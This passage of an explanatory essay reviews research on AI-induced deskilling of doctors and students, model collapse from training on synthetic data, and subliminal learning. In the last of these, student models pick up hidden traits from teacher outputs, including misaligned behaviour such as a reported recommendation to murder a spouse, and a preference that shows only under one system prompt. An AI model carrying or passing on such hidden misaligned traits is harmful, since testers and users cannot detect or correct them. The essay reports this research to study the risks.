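The workload was one such change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to a pause in Poland's national screening program, which let the clinics see more people from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment did not capture. The study had no record of how long doctors spent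 inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

Chance may also explain part of the fall. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as one would expect if they had started with an unusually good three months. The detection rate fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, and from 25.2 percent to the same 22.4 percent among the fourteen men. High rates tend to fall back toward the average without any outside cause, though the best performers may also have had more skill to lose.

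Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. They find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That is easier to believe than a loss of ability within three months. When discussing other possible causes, the researchers argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time, which also makes it less likely that AI had eroded those skills. Inattention would still harm patients, but it might disappear quickly once doctors knew they were working alone.

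A Norwegian trial offers some support for this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
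|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, in the simple burden model from the first section, most of the burden would clear soon after exposure ends, unlike heart damage from doxorubicin.

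The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish drop. The AI had not helped these doctors, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little reason to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, and what they learned could have hidden a loss of skill.

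### Months and years

Strömberg and colleagues (2026) covered a much longer period than the Polish study, using 30 months of records from 26,811 Chinese secondary school students, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). They estimate that after students adopted AI, their scores fell on closed-book exams and, in the longer run, on entrance exams. Their homework scores rose, so a teacher who looked only at homework would have missed the decline.

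These results would fit missed practice building up over the years. However, the study did not randomly assign students to use AI. Those who adopted it may already have been losing interest in their schoolwork, and even a real effect would mostly reflect things they never learned rather than skills they lost. The same paper describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people's accuracy on new questions, measured immediately after they used AI, declined from week to week. That study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could have caused the decline.

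Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. They also cite a review of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither finding establishes cause, since people with a poor sense of direction may rely more on navigation, and people in good cognitive health may find new devices easier to use.

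### The dose is the work handed over

In Liu's second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the final problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77 percent. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split among programmers, with those who delegated the work learning less than those who stayed engaged with it.

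AI can even raise unaided performance. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave an AI assistant to some of the 211 participants in an experiment. Those participants later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers this experiment.

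All these comparisons between kinds of use have the same weakness, which is that participants chose how to use the AI. The people in Liu's experiment who had access to the AI but did not use it solved 89 percent of the final problems, well above the control group. Since they did not use the AI, they probably did better because they were more able or more determined to begin with. People who ask for hints may likewise be more able or more determined than people who ask for answers.

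Randomized comparisons provide better evidence. In a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), unrestricted AI lowered students' later unaided scores, but a version designed to tutor largely avoided the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used the AI without restricting it. They gave most of their 704 participants an assistant that offered guidance on fraction problems and gave full answers only on request. Some randomly chosen participants also saw regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning.

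The feedback roughly halved the odds that participants would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on the later unaided test by about 50 percent. An alternative, awarding 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help but only 1 point after seeing the full solution, had no detectable effect on either outcome. Part of the feedback's benefit may have come from encouraging people to try harder rather than from reducing their requests for complete answers.

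Time spent with AI is therefore a poor measure of exposure. In the logic-puzzle study, the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved. The number of requests for help did not, once the researchers accounted for initial ability and independent effort. A worker who pastes in answers unread loses much practice, while one who checks every answer can spend the same hours with AI and lose little.

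### When does losing a skill matter?

Losing a skill may do no harm while the tool that replaced it is available. In a letter replying to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their effort to other tasks. If AI reliably spots adenomas, doctors can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. Calculators are a reassuring precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

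Occasional breakdowns alone would not justify giving up the AI. In the invented example from the start of this section, the doctor scores 78 with AI and 62 without it, while a doctor who never used it scores 70. The average patient would be worse off only if the AI were unavailable more than half the time.

However, an average doesn't show how failures are distributed. If many hospitals use the same system, a single outage leaves all of them relying on doctors with weakened skills on the same day. The 78 also includes only the kinds of mistake the AI made while someone was measuring it. If an update or an unfamiliar group of patients causes it to fail in a new way, the assisted score may also fall without anyone noticing.

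Humans are usually expected to catch an AI's mistakes. Hospitals keep a doctor in charge partly for this reason, and catching an adenoma the AI missed takes the same skill as finding one unaided. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre answers the argument "who cares if more cancer is identified" by warning that an unsupervised AI could repeat its errors on a massive scale. In aviation, according to research that Margondai and colleagues describe, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at the skills they need when it fails, which are keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

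The argument also fails when other skills depend on the lost one. A calculator can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters them will struggle with algebra. A junior programmer who never learns to debug may similarly struggle with more advanced work, and if employers also hire fewer beginners, there may be few people left to learn from.

Finally, the tool has to make up for the skill the person has lost. Before AI arrived in the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients. After it arrived, the same doctors found them in 25.3 percent of patients when they used AI and 22.4 percent when they did not, so using it appeared to help. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment, and every objection to the main result also applies to it. If the drop is real, patients were worse off than before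 even when doctors used AI.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. The Polish clinics had unaided examinations in which to see the drop only because they were already switching AI off on random days for a trial.

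## Does training on model outputs degrade later models?

Developers train AI models largely on text and images from the web, and a growing share of that material comes from earlier models. Faults in one model can therefore enter the training data of the next. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that these faults can build up when each model in a series is trained on its predecessor's outputs. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

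Model collapse, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' outputs, resembles a drug harm that appears in later generations. Mothers who took the hormone DES did not get the cancer that their daughters got. Similarly, a developer could test the first model in a series thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Collapse often takes several model generations to show, though, whereas DES harmed the next generation.

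### How rare cases disappear

A generative model estimates how common each kind of text or image is in its training data, then produces new examples by sampling from that estimate. Suppose a model has correctly learned that one medical record in 1,000 describes a certain rare disease, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 records sampled from it. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. A model that simply counted would then estimate the disease's frequency as zero and never generate a record of it for later models to learn from.

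By chance, the sample can also contain two or three such records, and on average the frequency does not change. An increase can later reverse, but once the frequency reaches zero, it stays there unless someone adds new real data. Rare cases therefore disappear one after another. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how a language model that learns only from synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced, ends up putting all the probability on a single outcome.

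Following Shumailov and colleagues, Xie and Hu name three sources of error:

- Statistical approximation error comes from learning from a limited sample, as in the example of the rare disease.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model lacks the capacity to represent the true distribution, however much data it has.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model.

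The method used to generate text can worsen the degradation. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that common methods favor likely sequences instead of sampling faithfully from the model's distribution. As a result, even a perfect model would produce text with too few rare cases.

### A loss of 1 percent per generation

The statistical error has an exact form in a simple case. Suppose the real data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and each model generation draws n samples from the last one's curve and fits a new curve to them. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the samples most probable. It sets the variance, a measure of spread, to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean:

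fitted variance = (1/n) × sum of (sample − sample mean)²

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this formula gives too small a variance, by a factor of (1 − 1/n) on average. The next generation starts from the smaller variance and shrinks it again. After t generations:

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 percent per generation and halves in about 69 generations. The share of variance lost follows the burden equation from the first section, with k = 1/n. That is why the example there also took 69 steps to reach half its ceiling.

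Someone testing a single generation would be looking for a 1 percent loss of variance. The fitted variance differs by about 14 percent from one set of 100 samples to another by chance, so the tester would have to repeat the experiment roughly 800 times to detect the loss reliably.

The average also understates how fast the variance falls in a typical series, because a few series in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. In the median series, the variance halves in about 34 generations. The standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the average variance constant, but the median still falls by about 1 percent per generation. According to Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) proved that the spread eventually shrinks to zero in a fully synthetic loop of this kind, even if sampling does not reduce it on average.

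Larger samples greatly slow the decline in variance. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance would take about 693,000 generations to halve. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kazdan and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues have argued on such grounds that the loss of variance is rarely a practical concern. This is a good reason not to worry about overall spread, but the rarest cases can still be lost. Something that occurs once in a million examples has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million.

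### Replacing or accumulating data

In the Gaussian example, each generation discards all earlier data and learns only from the latest model's outputs, a setup researchers call "replace". But developers have little reason to throw away old data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied the alternative, "accumulate", in which developers add each new batch to the existing data. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) summarize research finding that error can grow without limit when developers replace data but stays bounded when they accumulate it.

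Accumulation helps because each new batch matters less than the one before. If a developer keeps 100 real examples in the pool and adds 100 synthetic ones per round, the first synthetic batch makes up half the pool when it is added, while the ninth makes up only a tenth.

Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much protection this gives in the Gaussian case. Even if no one adds more real data, the expected squared error in the estimated mean never exceeds twice that of the first model, which learned from real data alone. In one of their examples, with 20 real samples at the start and 10 synthetic samples per round, the error rises by 74 percent. The error never comes back down, so later models remain worse than the first.

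### How much real data is enough?

In practice, people keep adding new writing and pictures to the web alongside the synthetic material. Earlier theories of this situation often assumed that developers could tell the two apart. Turgeman and Tirer drop that assumption. In their model each new batch is a mixture, and the learner treats every example alike. For each round they multiply two numbers:

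real share of the new batch × new batch's share of the whole pool

They then add up the products over all rounds. If the total grows without limit, the estimates converge to the truth, but if it levels off, some error remains forever.

When all batches are the same size, the new batch's share of the pool shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any fixed share of real data in each batch is enough, even 1 percent. That share can also fall toward zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t), which is about 11 percent by round 10,000, satisfies the criterion, but a share of 1/√t, which is about 1 percent by then, does not. The rate of decline matters because the supply of new human writing may be shrinking.

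The criterion concerns what happens after infinitely many rounds, and convergence can be extremely slow. As long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, though from a higher level. Above half, the error falls more slowly. Halving the squared error takes twice as much data when all of it is real, 32 times as much when 90 percent of each batch is synthetic, and about a million billion times as much at 99 percent, where a developer would never see the predicted recovery.

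The error can also rise before it falls. In the example with 20 initial samples and a synthetic share of 90 percent, it rises by 25 percent first. A short test can therefore show degradation in a series of models that eventually recovers, just as it can miss degradation that appears later.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained image models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Whenever each batch included some real images, later models produced better images than the first. But when the share of synthetic images was high, the models eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that a better training method or a larger model might remove the discrepancy.

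Another explanation is that the Gaussian theory covers only one of the three sources of error. A bell curve can match Gaussian data exactly, and maximum likelihood always finds the best fit, so sampling is the only source of error. A growing pool of data averages that error away. Neural networks also make errors because of limited capacity and imperfect training, and more data does not necessarily remove those errors.

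*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyzes how errors carry over when diffusion models are trained on earlier models' outputs. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In the setup analyzed, each generation learns from a mixture of fresh real data and the previous model's outputs, and no older data. If f is the share of fresh data, an error from m generations ago is reduced to (1 − f)^(2m) of its original size. The formula holds only up to constant factors, and only when each generation's own error is small.

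This is again the burden equation, with fresh data clearing a fraction k = 1 − (1 − f)² of the accumulated error in each generation. Some illustrative values, ignoring the constant factors, show how much depends on f:

| Fresh real data | Error cleared per generation | Level at which error settles, compared with one generation's error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 19% | 5 times |
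| 1% | 2% | 50 times |

If half the data were fresh, a one-generation test would come close to the long-run result. If only 1 percent were fresh, the test would show just a fiftieth of the eventual error, and the error would take about 35 generations to reach half its final size. Khelifa and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on artificial data for 20 generations. The distribution held steady when 90 percent of the data was fresh and gradually dispersed when only 10 percent was.

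Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible, which is true for someone who has only a degraded model and its outputs, because neither contains the missing cases. A developer who has kept the original data, or can collect more, is in a much better position. In Khelifa's analysis, fresh data gradually outweighs the old errors. By contrast, doctors cannot reverse the chronic heart damage from doxorubicin.

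### What counts as collapse

The papers disagree partly because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things, such as shrinking variance, growing error, invented content and loss of diversity. A series of models can have one of these problems without another.

Shi and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, with each later generation learning only from the previous one's images. They measured originality by the average distance between each generated image and the most similar training image. When the first model was trained on 32,768 real photographs, the early generations produced new images, but within several generations the models could only copy their training data. With 1,024 photographs, the first model was already copying.

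Variance was a poor warning sign of this loss of originality, because the images bunched into many tight clusters that stayed spread over roughly the same range as before. Entropy, a measure of variety that accounts for such bunching, tracked the loss far better. Someone who defined collapse as vanishing variance could have looked at the same models and concluded that collapse was too slow to matter.

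The amount of synthetic data that researchers consider dangerous also depends on how they define collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1 percent was enough to cause it, while Turgeman and Tirer prove that a model can avoid collapse even when 99 percent of its data is synthetic. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows. Their synthetic data has a fixed flaw, and a model trained on more of it only reproduces that flaw more faithfully. Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic data gets better over time, because the model that produces it keeps learning from new real examples. Both results can be correct, and which one applies depends on whether the models generating text on the web are improving.

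Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested small language models from the Llama and Gemma families. In each model generation, the latest model rewrote the entire previous dataset, and the researchers then added a fixed amount of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100 percent in the first generation to about 15 percent in the sixth. They could not reliably observe collapse in tests of fewer than six generations.

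This experiment is harsher than ordinary accumulation. The dataset grew, but the model had rewritten all the older human text, and no original survived more than one stage. Developers who keep their archives would probably see a slower decline, or none. Models tend to be overconfident about their own text, so the researchers changed the training method to skip any word the model already predicts with high confidence. This delayed collapse and let the models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

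### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Testers cannot wait six or more generations to find out whether a commercial model has collapsed. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) try to forecast the outcome. They study rare modes, which are small clusters of similar examples, such as a few pictures of bags in a collection of mostly T-shirts. They train each model on 128 examples, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. They count a series of models as failed if, after six rounds of retraining, the model produces typical members of the rare mode at less than half the original rate.

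The forecast combines a calculation with an experiment. If the researchers know how often a model generates bags, they can calculate the exact probability that the next training set will contain any given number of them. They then train many models for one generation on sets with different numbers of bags and record how many typical bags each model produces. Chaining the probabilities over six rounds gives the risk of failure. The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full six-round series that tested them.

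On simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of model. In one experiment with pictures of clothing, the researchers added noise to the synthetic images before retraining. They predicted a 34.6 percent risk of failure and observed 35.4 percent. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each model copies the proportions in its training set, gave 21 percent.

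That experiment also shows how a rare group can decay unnoticed. After six rounds, an automatic classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, about the same as at the start, so a tester who only counted bags would have missed the problem. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The noise was distorting realistic bags while turning some T-shirts into images that the classifier took for bags.

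A forecast like this could serve as an early marker of collapse, much as a heart biopsy can reveal doxorubicin damage before a patient has symptoms. Despite the paper's title, the test does not yet rely on one generation alone, because Zhang and colleagues first ran short pilot series to obtain realistic starting models and saved outputs from as late as the fifth round. The method's advantage is that it needs fewer training runs. In the clothing experiments without noise, it made smaller errors with 5,694 runs than a method based on full series made with 18,816.

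The forecasts had a more serious weakness with the tenth type of model, a standard version of a diffusion method called DDIM, where they were off by 16.4 percentage points. The model produced more outliers each round, and by the sixth they made up 47 percent of its samples on the rare side of the data. The forecast assumes that a model responds to a given training count in much the same way every round, so it fails when that response changes. The researchers could detect this drift only by following a series for several rounds.

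The method also requires the tester to choose the rare group in advance. That is easy with two kinds of clothing and 128 images, but nobody could list every rare disease, dialect or programming error in a large language model's training data, and a tester could infer little about the others from a forecast for one.

### Does falling loss rule out collapse?

The best evidence from practice comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. If synthetic data were seriously degrading commercial models, they should be getting worse at predicting human text, but OpenAI's figures show its models getting better at prediction.

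In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A tester gives a model part of a text and records the probability the model assigns to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and a lower loss is better.

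OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had held out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

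In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the scores of 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The size of the acceleration is open to question. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out sample is small, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the acceleration does not appear in two broader measures of AI capability. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing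 to scale up pretraining for two years.

These doubts matter less for the question of collapse, because the loss fell on any of these readings. That is strong evidence against a general collapse at OpenAI so far, but weaker evidence that synthetic data does no harm, since better methods and more computing power could have outweighed any damage. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of synthetic data.

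A model can also forget a rare subject with little change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 1,000 belongs to a subject that a new model has nearly forgotten, and that the average loss on those tokens rises from 3 to 10. The typical probability of the correct token drops from 5 percent to less than 0.005 percent, but the overall loss rises by only 7/1,000, or 0.007. Ordinary progress would have offset that increase in about four months at the pace before February 2026, and in 16 days at the later pace.

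The average is somewhat sensitive to rare cases, because the logarithm penalizes very low probabilities heavily. If a model gave zero probability to a token that appeared, its loss would be infinite. But the penalty applies only if the rare case is in the sample, and a small sample of one company's code contains no rare diseases or minority dialects. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that perplexity mainly reflects fluency and does not measure how many facts a model has retained. They test retention separately, by checking whether a model gives a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one.

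The choice of code may also inflate later models' scores. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found that a small Llama model, after further training, was much more confident about text it had generated than about other unseen text. If AI wrote any of the code in OpenAI's sample, a newer model trained on similar outputs might score well partly because it resembles its predecessors, a tendency that a test for collapse should penalize.

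A better test would use human text from before chatbots were common and report each successive model's loss on rare subjects separately. Xie and Hu recommend watching for falling entropy, fewer distinct phrases and worse performance on rare names. They say performance on rare names declines early. OpenAI's single average could keep improving while all three of these measures got worse.

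## Can a model pass hidden traits to its successors?

Developers often train one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This technique, called distillation, can give a small, cheap model many of the abilities of a large one. Developers also use it to carry abilities from one model generation to the next. In model collapse, the student loses knowledge that the teacher had. A student can also pick up an unintended trait from its teacher, one that nobody could find by reading the training data.

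### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They instructed a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they further trained a second copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the numbers. The student was not given the instruction. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

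Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, one with harmful tendencies. They removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers. When a user complained about their husband, it recommended murdering him in his sleep, as Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often smaller models gave misaligned answers after training on numbers generated by a malicious teacher model. The rate rose from zero to 29.5 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but stayed below 1 percent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

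### Why the content of the data doesn't matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, according to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

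A simplified version of the argument takes one line. Suppose training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of that movement that points toward the teacher is proportional to:

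Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, and it brings the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This is true for any inputs, including random numbers. If the student started from different parameters, the two models would not share J and the argument would fail.

The proof covers only a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement that guarantees nothing once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

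In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined longer training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The researchers trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting parameters to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using images of random noise. The student recognized 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing.

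On average, the student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have taught it digits, with a cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). But 78 percent of the steps tilted toward digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight tilt from every step, the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent.

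### Drift along a trait direction

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because that teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its instructions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer. Training on the teacher's numbers builds a similar vector into the student. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the data, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

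Liu and colleagues tracked how the trait builds up. For each of the teacher's responses they calculated a preference gap:

gap = log-probability with the biased instructions − average log-probability with neutral instructions

A sequence of numbers with a positive gap is slightly more likely to come from a model told to love owls. A biased teacher's responses have a positive gap on average, though many do not. The researchers then measured how far the student drifted along the direction that separates biased from neutral behavior.

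The gap of a single example only weakly predicted the drift it caused in one step, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27. When the data were sorted into ten groups by gap and a student was trained on each for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. The trait therefore behaves like a burden that accumulates during training, and someone who inspected examples one at a time would be unlikely to notice it.

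The drift can also occur without any visible change in behavior. Llama students trained on malicious Llama data drifted in the malicious direction while giving almost no malicious answers. But drift is an imperfect marker, because Llama students trained on data from other models drifted even further and also stayed harmless.

### How robust is the effect?

In September 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría published *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They confirmed the original animal result in Qwen and extended it to actors and politicians. Each teacher generated 30,000 sequences, of which the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. A Qwen student whose teacher was instructed to admire Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student whose teacher had no such instructions.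 Traits also passed through chess moves, though less strongly than through numbers.

Other cases showed weak or opposite effects. Ministral-8B acquired almost nothing from any teacher. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. The theorem predicts movement toward the teacher, but evidently that movement doesn't always produce the teacher's behavior.

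Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. They found that traits transferred best with add-ons of intermediate size and did not transfer when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer in three models when they trained all the parameters.

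In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later transferred preferences with full training in Pythia-160M, a very small model. LoRA therefore isn't necessary, although it may make transfer easier.

Nief and colleagues' other finding matters more for safety testing. They trained a student model, Qwen, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student then named wolves in 97.9 percent of answers with the same prompt, but in only 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual prompt. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it also means that a tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt would have missed the preference.

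### Do teacher and student need the same base?

Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students and counted those that favored the target animal more strongly than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19 percent met it, and their median gain was 0.8 points. Transfer is therefore much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but it can happen without one.

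The result was different with on-policy distillation, a method whose use is growing. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and among the smaller models compared directly, sharing a base model did not consistently help. This transfer is easier to explain, because the student is trained on the probability the teacher gives to "bear" even where the word never appears. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer.

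How strongly a teacher shows a trait also doesn't fully predict how much of it the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers documents that stated the preference for bears at the start, and others documents that stated it at the end. Both groups showed the preference about equally, but the teachers given it at the start passed on much less of it.

### Learning from text about AI

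A trait could also reach later models through public writing about AI. People write about how AI systems behave, or might behave, and developers then train new models on that writing. This can happen even if the old and new models don't share a base model, and the text describes the behavior openly.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one link in this chain in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they describe as the first controlled study of the question. They trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then had each model choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios came from articles and matched the topics of the added documents, while others came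 from textbooks and did not.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount plus bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount plus good behavior | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing between two options would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the model trained on extra bad behavior did no worse than chance. The added documents also made no difference on the textbook scenarios. The evidence that good examples teach good choices is much stronger. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

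Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in safety and helpfulness. The benefit of good examples lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had been trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the usual text. But the model trained on extra text about bad behavior also did better than the usual one. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away later. If so, news of one model's misconduct could make its successors safer.

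This route resembles a slow pathway because it depends on what people write. The study tested only the last step, the effect of text on a model. It did not test whether a real model's misconduct leads people to write enough to change the next model. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what it would do when acting on its own.

### How common are the conditions?

Egan and colleagues call distillation one of the most widely used techniques in language model development. Kitkana and Arora note that it often works better when the student starts from parameters derived from the teacher's, which gives developers a reason to create the riskiest condition on purpose. Model-written training data is also common in research. Tice and colleagues, for example, used six models to write the nearly 15 million documents in their experiment.

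The risk is probably greatest within a single company. A developer that improves its model by training the same base on the current version's outputs meets the shared-base condition. A rival that trains a different base on those outputs usually does not, and would be more likely to acquire the model's abilities than its hidden preferences. Cloud and colleagues warned, in a passage quoted by Live Science, that a model misaligned at any point in development might pass the misalignment on to later versions.

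The effect may also be weaker in companies' practice, because a developer would normally mix other data into fine-tuning, while the students in the number experiments learned only from the teacher's outputs. The traits tested were also simple. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider this a limitation and want research on more complex traits.

### How close is the match to DES?

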